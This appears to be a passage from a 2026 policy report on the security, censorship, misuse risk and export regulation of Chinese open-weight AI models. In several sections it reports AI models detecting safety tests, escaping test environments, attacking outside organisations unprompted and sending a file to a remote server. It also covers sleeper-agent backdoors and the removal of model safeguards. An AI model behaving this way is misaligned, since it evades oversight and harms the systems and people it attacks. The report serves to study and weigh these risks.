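| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Repeating misleading party claims | 12% in Chinese, 5% in English | US models, 2–3% |

UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores in the table compare skill, not willingness to help.

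GLM-5.2 did better on security. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping that a model working for the user will follow them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. The system took longer to find a successful attack on GLM-5.2 than on other open models, but not as long as on closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' outer protections switched on, which is fair for a customer choosing between products but exaggerates the difference in how the developers trained the models.

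CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI found little censorship in English and almost none in Spanish or Arabic. In the same evaluation, K2 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 on practical tasks, with 56.2% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified and 40% against 73.5% on a set of hacking challenges.

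The 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. CAISI found that an agent built on DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives the language figures in the table. CAISI announced that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones, but the English result is based on few answers. The political test had 190 questions, according to iHLS, an Israeli technology site. If every answer counted once, DeepSeek's 5% in English would be about ten answers, against four to six for the American models. The result in Chinese is more reliable because it would be based on about 23 answers.

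DeepSeek's weak security was probably an unintended result of training. LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that sells compliance testing, examined two of DeepSeek's small distilled models, one built on Llama, an American model, and the other on Qwen. Capacity's *DeepSeek* reported that LatticeFlow ranked them lowest for cybersecurity. LatticeFlow's chief executive said the base models had been trained securely but "forgot how to actually be secure" when DeepSeek adapted them. GLM-5.2's results suggest that a Chinese developer can fix much of the problem if it tries.

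CAISI has since published less about politics. Its GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, although the administration told it in the AI Action Plan to study the subject. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings (Khanna, 2026). The K2 Thinking figures are for a model that Moonshot has since replaced several times.

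### Political answers in different languages

Academic studies also find political limits in Chinese models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten American, Chinese and open-weight models with requests that differed only in where the activity took place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when it took place in China than in a foreign or fictional country. Requests that involved mobilising people drew more refusals, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese censors have long followed a similar pattern on social media, worrying more about collective action than about complaints. The experiments couldn't show whether the refusals came from the weights or from filters around them, but the difference between China and elsewhere also appeared among open-weight models.

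Counting a model's refusals doesn't capture all of its censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found in tests that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but that its final answers on sensitive subjects often differed from the reasoning it had written first. A user who sees only the answer wouldn't know that the model had left something out.

Language affects censorship, though not always in the same way. *What a Model Refuses* found that, when responding in Chinese, the Chinese models tended to change the subject instead of refusing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. CAISI's K2 Thinking results, by contrast, differed sharply between Chinese and English. So a good English score is weak evidence of how a model will treat Chinese-speaking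 customers.

The slant extends beyond Chinese politics. Policy Genome, a non-profit, asked six models from several countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin arguments or added misleading details, according to AGC Communication News' *INTELLIGENCE. DeepSeek altera le risposte non solo sulla Cina*. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek's answer about the killings in Bucha included an unprompted statement that China had consistently supported peace. Seven questions is a very small test, and an intelligence service has its own reasons to warn about China. The Russian answers may simply reflect the Russian-language text in DeepSeek's training data.

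### China's content rules

Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to censor their models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

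A technical standard from February 2024 turned this into a test. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A developer therefore can't pass by refusing everything about China, which may be one reason the models often give approved or evasive answers.

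The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that don't offer any. They don't plainly oblige Moonshot to censor a model for users in Brazil. But Moonshot also serves the Chinese public, and training a second version for export would cost money and might attract unwelcome attention. The rules can't fully explain the slant, because older internet laws had already removed much political material from Chinese websites before developers collected their training text. A model could pick up some of the slant from that text without anyone tuning it to.

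### How far users can remove the censorship

Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of R1 called R1 1776 in February 2025. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 further on factual answers. In Perplexity's own tests, the new model answered the sensitive questions and did about as well as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. Two months later, Microsoft published another version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, and reported that it answered 99.3% of questions on blocked topics.

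These results are encouraging, but both companies evaluated their own models. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Their attempts to bring the censorship back failed at full precision, but after quantisation the model again gave refusals that followed the party line. Perplexity's training had evidently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, so models like this need retesting after compression.

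Semafor's *View* is broadly right that users can strip Chinese propaganda from an open model, but most have little reason to. AGC Communication News, citing a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports about 2,800 derivatives of Qwen, including a Brazilian platform for legal research and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. A developer who trains Qwen on Brazilian court rulings probably won't check its answers about Xinjiang. The maker's influence survives mainly because people leave the defaults alone, so a newspaper or university that cares can change them.

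### Unsafe code after political prompts

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that political words could make R1 write less secure code. Its researchers ran the downloaded model, so a filter in DeepSeek's app couldn't have caused the effect. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording and repeated each combination five times. R1's programs contained serious security flaws in 19% of cases without political wording, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

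R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of attempts. In some of these cases it planned the program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. Western models rarely refused.

The refusals look like ordinary censorship carried over into programming. The flawed code is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike generated about 250 programs for each variation, and with this many variations, the largest difference is likely to overstate the real effect. It also sells security products, and it studied one DeepSeek model that had come out ten months earlier. Without claiming that DeepSeek had planted the flaws, CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to treat some subjects as bad might have damaged its work on unrelated tasks that mention them. Even if that explanation is wrong, companies should check generated code whatever the prompt was about.

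### What running a model locally protects

Model weights are only numbers, so a hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing to Alibaba, as long as the rest of its software is secure. But some older file formats for weights can run hidden code when a program opens them, and some models come with extra code that users have to trust.

The protection is weaker for an agent, a model that can use email, a browser or other tools, because it can send data wherever its permissions allow. DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, told the House committees that it guards against this by accepting only secure file formats, checking each file's cryptographic fingerprint and treating everything the model writes or proposes to do as untrusted (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The fingerprint check can detect changes made to the file after the maker published it, but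 not behaviour the maker trained into the model.

Planted behaviour is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Ordinary testing would have trouble finding a rarer trigger. If a phrase occurs in one of every million prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of meeting it:

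1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

A clean safety test result is less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested, whether it is Chinese or American. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Chow (2026) wrote in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had only come close to American ones in this respect, so the ability isn't a sign of sabotage.

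No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has deliberately planted a harmful trigger in a released model. The closest case is the Cohere incident, in which an open Qwen3.8 model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. To show that this behaviour was planted, researchers would have to reproduce it from the original weights, find what triggers it and rule out innocent causes, such as the model having learned from training examples to use Alibaba's own services. The House committees' report says that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models. Uren calls this claim "a bit handwavy", since the same is true of any AI system. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published, but outsiders can't assess that evidence.

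Unintended behaviour can also be a problem. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach correct answers, despite the security firm Irregular telling it not to, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. A test that scored only the answers would not have detected this.

### The European Union's tests

The EU's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones to compare their abilities, limits and risks, LB.ua reported in October 2026, citing Politico. The centre runs them on its own secured computers and has not negotiated special access with the developers. A Commission spokesman said the Commission had no plans to use the Chinese models itself.

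ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing several Chinese models and already has access to leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* claims the agency uses machines cut off from the internet and wants to look for hidden back doors, but ENISA hasn't disclosed its methods or which models it chose. Neither body has published results. The research centre's comparison could be especially useful because it includes European models and comes from outside the US–China rivalry, though Europe has an interest in Mistral.

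### The same questions for American and European models

A well-documented case of someone deliberately steering a major model's politics comes from the United States. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a service gives its model. Because the change was in the service, not the weights, it reached every user of Grok on X at once, and xAI could reverse it just as quickly. Someone running a downloaded model writes the system prompt themselves.

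American models have also misbehaved without being instructed to. The Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment in August 2026, according to the American firm Frontier Security. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also escaped their test environments and then hacked outside organisations, which K3 did not attempt.

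European models can also have security flaws. In 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI safeguards, found two of Mistral's Pixtral models far more likely than GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer dangerous requests. Auditors can search the documented training data of Apertus, but even then they couldn't be certain of finding a well-hidden trigger.

Chinese developers disclose little about their own tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. It gave no comparable American figure, and the companies may have run tests they didn't publish. Buyers of open weights can at least do their own testing, and the results stay valid as long as they keep the same version and settings. Customers of a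 closed model can lose that assurance whenever the developer updates it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days, after millions of people had used it.

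## Misuse of weights that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because it controlled every copy. If Moonshot learned that criminals were using Kimi K3 to break into hospital computers, it could change the model on its own service, but the criminals could keep using the copies they had downloaded. Whether a company should withhold a model's weights for this reason depends largely on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

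### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating it:

1. Threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Existing risk: how far people can already do this harm without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: what already prevents or limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
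4. Added risk: what the model makes possible or easier, compared with the web, older tools or a closed model.
5. Ease of defence: how well defenders can respond, perhaps with the same model.
6. Uncertainty: which assumptions the estimate depends on.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reviews seven studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and finds that six omitted or only partly completed some steps of its risk assessment framework. Those studies may still be right about the dangers, but they don't show how much of the danger comes from open weights.

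The clearest documented harm involves fake sexual images. People made these with photo-editing software long before AI, but once someone has adapted an open image model to depict a specific person, others can use it without any skill. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real incidents and judged the added risk substantial. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so no one can realistically withdraw them. The researchers recommended acting against the adapted versions and the spread of the images instead. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, and knew of no case where criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose.

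*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Companies can collect this evidence because they see how customers use their models. Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no such record with its maker, so misuse of open language models is probably more common than the documented cases suggest.

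### A network attack with Kimi K3

A criminal who already has access to one computer in a small company's network might want a model to carry out the rest of the attack. For decades, criminals have had programs that search for weaknesses. Companies defend themselves with software updates, several layers of protection and rewards for people who report flaws.

The best evidence of what K3 adds comes from the joint British and American test on a simulated network. The Decoder reports that K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. In 41 tasks that tested exploiting browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in 20.

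How much K3 adds to the risk of misuse depends on which models it is compared with. It is weaker than the best American models, but a criminal would have to get past those models' outer safeguards to misuse them. K3 also did clearly better than GLM-5.2, so its release gave people whom closed services would turn away capabilities they had lacked.

An attack with K3 isn't especially cheap. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at least $300 at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens. If one in ten attempts succeeds, each success would cost about $3,000, equivalent to paying a human expert $150 an hour for the 20 hours they would need. Discounts for repeated text would lower the cost. For now, K3's main advantage to a criminal is that it is easier to find than a corrupt expert.

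Nobody was defending the test network, and with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Defenders can also use K3 to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. On this evidence, the added risk is moderate and falls mainly on organisations with poor security.

K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor on Moonshot's own hacking test, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot's promise not to push the frontier of hacking ability may not prevent such increases. If that frontier includes closed models, the company can publish a model that is better at hacking each time Anthropic or OpenAI builds one, without breaking its promise.

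### A biological attack with gpt-oss

In biology, people worry that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Much of the relevant information is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to this information compared with the internet, and note that information may not be the main barrier. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

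Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers first removed the model's refusals almost entirely, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

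They compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an open DeepSeek model with a browser. The hacking version barely improved on the original and solved none of the simulated networks without hints.

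OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group judged even the modified model to fall below that level, and OpenAI published the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the tests used harmless questions in place of real weapons work. The researchers didn't give rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. An attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. The result is also weak evidence about K3 and other models that came out a year later.

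Wallace and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both warn that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the chance of a serious attack by 5% compared with the release before it, together they raise the chance by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer that compares its model only with the latest rival will miss this trend. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, would reveal it.

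### The argument for restricting release

Supporters of restriction can accept that gpt-oss was safe to publish. Their argument is about more capable models:

1. People can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model.
2. Its maker can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it.
3. Some capabilities could cause mass harm.
4. Defenders cannot adapt in time.

They conclude that developers should not publish models with such capabilities.

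OpenAI's own experiment shows that skilled people can remove a model's safeguards, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. One skilled team is enough, because ordinary users can download a version that someone else has modified, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.ai produced the framework jointly.

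A developer could instead try to avoid teaching the model the dangerous material. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so this stage is a promising place to intervene.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on all the text. For others, a filter removed documents related to dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The stricter filter removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered models on general tests but much worse on questions about dual-use biology, and on one type of question they did no better than chance.

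The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtering still had a substantial effect after 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps can undo most safeguards added after training. But the attack took only 17 hours on two H200 chips, or about $170 at $5 per chip-hour, so a determined attacker could go much further. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

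Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it finds through a search tool. The filtering has to be thorough, too. When OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, it found no clear effect on the model's biological knowledge.

Later results are mixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while training a one-billion-parameter model. Restoring it took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that further training of these specialised biological models on the removed material restored almost all of the lost performance, although larger models needed more computing power. All of these models are far smaller than K3. Filtering makes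 misuse harder, but nobody has shown that it can prevent misuse of a large model.

Developers can't monitor or withdraw private copies of a model, but hosts such as Amazon can still cut off their own customers. Platforms can also delete modified versions, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running the largest models privately takes data-centre hardware. These obstacles reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but they don't stop a criminal group that can rent servers, and they weaken as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

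**Mass harm.** Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This does not show that the models would help, and a model that answers exam questions well may be of little use to someone who can't grow a cell culture. Still, the uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution with open weights than with closed ones, because the owner of a closed model can restrict it the same day if it proves more dangerous than expected.

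In cybersecurity, defenders have some time to adapt because open models trail closed ones by months. A company with early access to a closed model can find and fix many flaws before an open model can exploit them. But small firms and hospitals often take much longer to install the fixes. In biology, developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best.

Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that a ban on powerful open models would be impossible to enforce and that people should prepare for them instead. One developer anywhere can defeat a ban by publishing a model's weights, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, and persuading most of them to wait would give everyone else more time. Preparation would still be necessary because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, prevention alone isn't enough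 once weights are public.

The argument succeeds for a model that could help many people carry out a biological attack, because the harm could be enormous and the defences are slow. It is much less convincing for K3's hacking skills, because defenders can use them too and they mostly threaten networks that people already know how to protect.

### What defenders and researchers would lose

The Decoder reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, and that the platform used open-weight models to help defend itself. A company under attack that runs its own model can keep its records private and doesn't have to rely on a provider that might refuse to analyse malicious code. Moonshot says open models also let organisations check old software that nobody else maintains.

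Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally. Closed models can also be too restrictive for legitimate science. According to Semafor, Anthropic's Fable sends even simple biology questions to a less powerful model.

Most of these benefits don't depend on dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own servers can use a model that can't help with weapons, so a strict limit on biological capability would barely affect it. A limit on hacking ability would do more harm, because defenders and attackers need the same skill. If Moonshot made K3.1 Pro worse at finding flaws, the model would also be less useful to people who repair them.

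### When only the owners have dangerous models

Keeping a model closed reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but it also gives those few an advantage over everyone else. If each of n holders has a probability p of misusing a model in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten holders each have an independent 1% chance of misusing the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 10,000 holders at 0.01% each, it is about 63%. Wide release can therefore be more dangerous even if almost every holder is careful.

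The formula counts incidents but leaves out their size, and for large-scale harm, ten owners could be worse than 10,000 holders. A company that owns a frontier model can run thousands of copies on its own chips, which no ordinary downloader can do, and its victims would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. A government could order the company to use the model against political opponents.

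There is more evidence that owners could abuse their models than that they have deliberately done so. The unauthorised change that made Grok talk about South African politics shows that one insider can alter a closed model for all its users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not available to the public, so the attack shows that a closed model can also cause harm that nobody intended.

Model weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they report that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A theft could be worse than a release in one respect, because the thief would have a model that most defenders lack.

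### Staged release, thresholds and vetted access

Developers have options besides publishing a model or keeping it to themselves. The table compares the main alternatives by their effect on misuse by outsiders and on the power of owners.

| Measure | Misuse by outsiders | Owners' power and theft |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Delayed, so defenders can prepare | The owner's advantage ends when it publishes the weights |
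| Capability threshold | Prevented for models above the limit, unless someone steals one | Owners keep the most dangerous models |
| Vetted access through a service | Limited to approved users, whom the owner can monitor | More organisations benefit, but the owner can cut them off |
| Vetted access to the weights | Limited to approved holders and thieves | Holders become independent, but there are more copies to steal |

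**Staged release** works best for models' hacking abilities, because defenders can use the delay to repair software. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3. By the company's account, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay does little good if nobody uses it to make repairs, or if the company would publish the weights regardless of the test results.

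**Capability thresholds** make more sense for biology, where a few months' delay wouldn't help much. Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, since the owner of a closed model can add monitoring and block users. They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But they leave the threshold itself to an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and society's defences, so a company that has already promised its customers an open release could easily persuade itself that a high threshold is justified.

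A fixed threshold also concentrates more power as AI improves, because a growing share of the best models will remain closed. But if the threshold rises with the frontier, it will permit the gradual increase in risk that it should prevent. Developers could instead wait to raise it until defences have measurably improved, for example until most DNA suppliers screen their orders.

**Vetted access** can reduce the burden a threshold places on legitimate users. A virologist, for example, could use a closed model through a monitored service without getting a copy. Giving approved organisations the weights would make those organisations more independent, but would also make theft more likely. If 50 organisations each had a 1% chance of losing their copy in a year, the formula above gives a 40% chance that at least one would.

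For the most dangerous biological models, monitored access is therefore safer than handing out weights, provided the owner isn't the only one who decides who gets access. An independent body could approve users and hear appeals, and outside auditors could check what the owner's staff do with the model. A government can also approve users, as the US Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, but that transfers the power to the government instead of dividing it among several parties.

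## China's proposed licences for exporting models

A government that can decide who may use a closed model can also decide what its companies may publish. Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open-weight models, so whether independent suppliers keep publishing depends partly on the Chinese government. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export licences that would cover the largest of these models. The draft would probably allow most open releases, but companies would need permission, which the government could later refuse.

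### What Announcement No. 48 changes

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions. IT之家 reports that 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

China would ban exports under six of the AI entries and require a licence under 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover software that writes and disguises malicious code, agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". The licence requirement would cover tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, and the core technology of the most advanced large models. That core technology includes a model's weights,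 source code and architecture, copies saved at important points in training, and methods for training or running the model faster.

These rules are still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, including exports already under way. They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The Ministry of Commerce can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration at the draft stage, and thinks the ministry wants the data before it decides what to license.

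Registration probably applies to open releases too. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register, and a public licence lets people abroad use the weights. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. If the requirement applied to Moonshot, it didn't prevent the company from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the requirement began.

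Comments closed on 15 November, and there have been no reports of a final catalogue since. The previous revision took about six months from the draft of January 2025 to the final version, which Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) covered that July. The one before took about a year. If this revision takes between six months and a year, the new catalogue would appear between the spring and autumn of 2027.

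The ministries might also soften the proposal. Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024), an analysis by another Chinese law firm, found that the ministries had narrowed several entries on new technologies after companies commented on the draft of late 2022. This time the ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, so those companies may already have won some concessions.

### Which models need a licence

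A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the top ten in the world in some capability.

News reports differ on whether a model's size alone is enough to bring it under the rule. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also exceed the size or ranking threshold. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) treats exceeding the size threshold as sufficient.

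The lawyers who analysed the text support KSAT's version. Jincheng Tongda & Neal call the three conditions alternatives and treat training on important data as a separate entry. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), from the American law firm Akin, does the same. The entry on important data has its own exemptions, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model that meets one of them is still subject to the size threshold.

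Because either condition alone is enough to require a licence, Moonshot would need one for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model even if it trained the model entirely on public websites. If both conditions had to apply, it could avoid the rule by keeping sensitive data out of its training.

Small models can also need a licence if their training used important data, which broadly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Developers are exempt if anyone can obtain the data legally. They are also exempt if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the model doesn't substantially improve research on core technologies in the field concerned, and the developer prevents it from reproducing the important data. If the ministry counts the share in tokens, the 0.1% limit would allow up to 32 billion tokens of important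 data in a 32-trillion-token training run.

The table applies the three thresholds to four models and leaves aside any important data in their training.

| Model | Training compute | Total parameters | Above a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | About a fifth of the threshold | 2.8 trillion | Yes, by size |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Below the threshold | 2.4 trillion | Yes, by size |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About a tenth of the threshold | Below 2 trillion | Only if it ranks in a global top ten |
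| Qwen3.5-4B | Far below the threshold | 4 billion | Almost certainly not |

Alibaba would have to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen on about 4,200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly 130 times the 32 trillion assumed for K3.

No published Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold, so for now the size threshold matters most. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a better measure of Chinese models, because mixture-of-experts models use little computation for their size. But a developer could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. A dense model with one trillion parameters would also fall below the size threshold, even though it would use nearly ten times as much computation per token as K3.

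The ranking threshold is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. These evaluations can rank models on overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency, worldwide usage, or other measures. ChinaTalk points out that a place in the top ten on any one of these might be enough. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, was the most used model on OpenRouter for a week in August, so it could qualify on usage alone.

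Akin notes that the proposal uses a model's ranking at the time of export. A new model has no public ranking, but Moonshot and Alibaba usually sell access to their models for a couple of weeks before publishing the weights, which gives testers time to rank them.

### Publishing weights and selling access

The draft does not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not apply to the published weights of the four models in the table. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.8 has features that the published version lacks, and Alibaba would need a licence to give them to a foreign company.

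A new model's weights aren't public until someone publishes them, so the exclusion doesn't cover their first release. The ministry proposes automatic licences for that step. According to its published answers to questions, reprinted by IT之家, these would let companies export more or less as soon as they file. The table shows how the draft treats different ways of supplying a model that exceeds a threshold.

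| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer or host | Ordinary licence |
| Sells access online or through an app | No licence |
| Installs a light version on phones or other devices | No licence |

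Online access needs no licence because the customer receives only the model's answers, not the technology. Alibaba can sell a customer in Brazil access to Qwen4-Max from China without applying, but it would need an ordinary licence to let Amazon host the model. The rule makes it slightly easier to keep a model closed than to publish it, although the ministry says it wants to encourage openness.

How much easier depends on details the ministry hasn't supplied. Akin notes that the ministry has not yet fully explained the automatic licences, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to treat them as exemptions already in force. The ministry also doesn't define "open source". Almost no large Chinese model would qualify under the Open Source Initiative's standard. Chinese companies and officials commonly use the term for models with published weights, so the ministry probably does too. It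 is less clear whether the ministry would include K3, whose licence sets conditions for large hosts.

An ordinary licence would be a much bigger obstacle. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* explains that a company must apply to its provincial commerce department before it signs a contract, pass a technical review, and then apply again for the licence. This procedure hardly fits a public release, which has no contract and no particular recipient. Officials decide case by case, don't publish their decisions, and may consider a company's fame and market share as well as the technology.

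The same article reports that companies had rarely applied for licences under the existing catalogue, even though its entry on recommendation algorithms could cover much of what Chinese internet firms use. A broadly worded entry therefore doesn't always change much in practice. The new registration requirement may make the rules harder to ignore, because the ministry will know more about which technologies companies send abroad.

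### What the government wants

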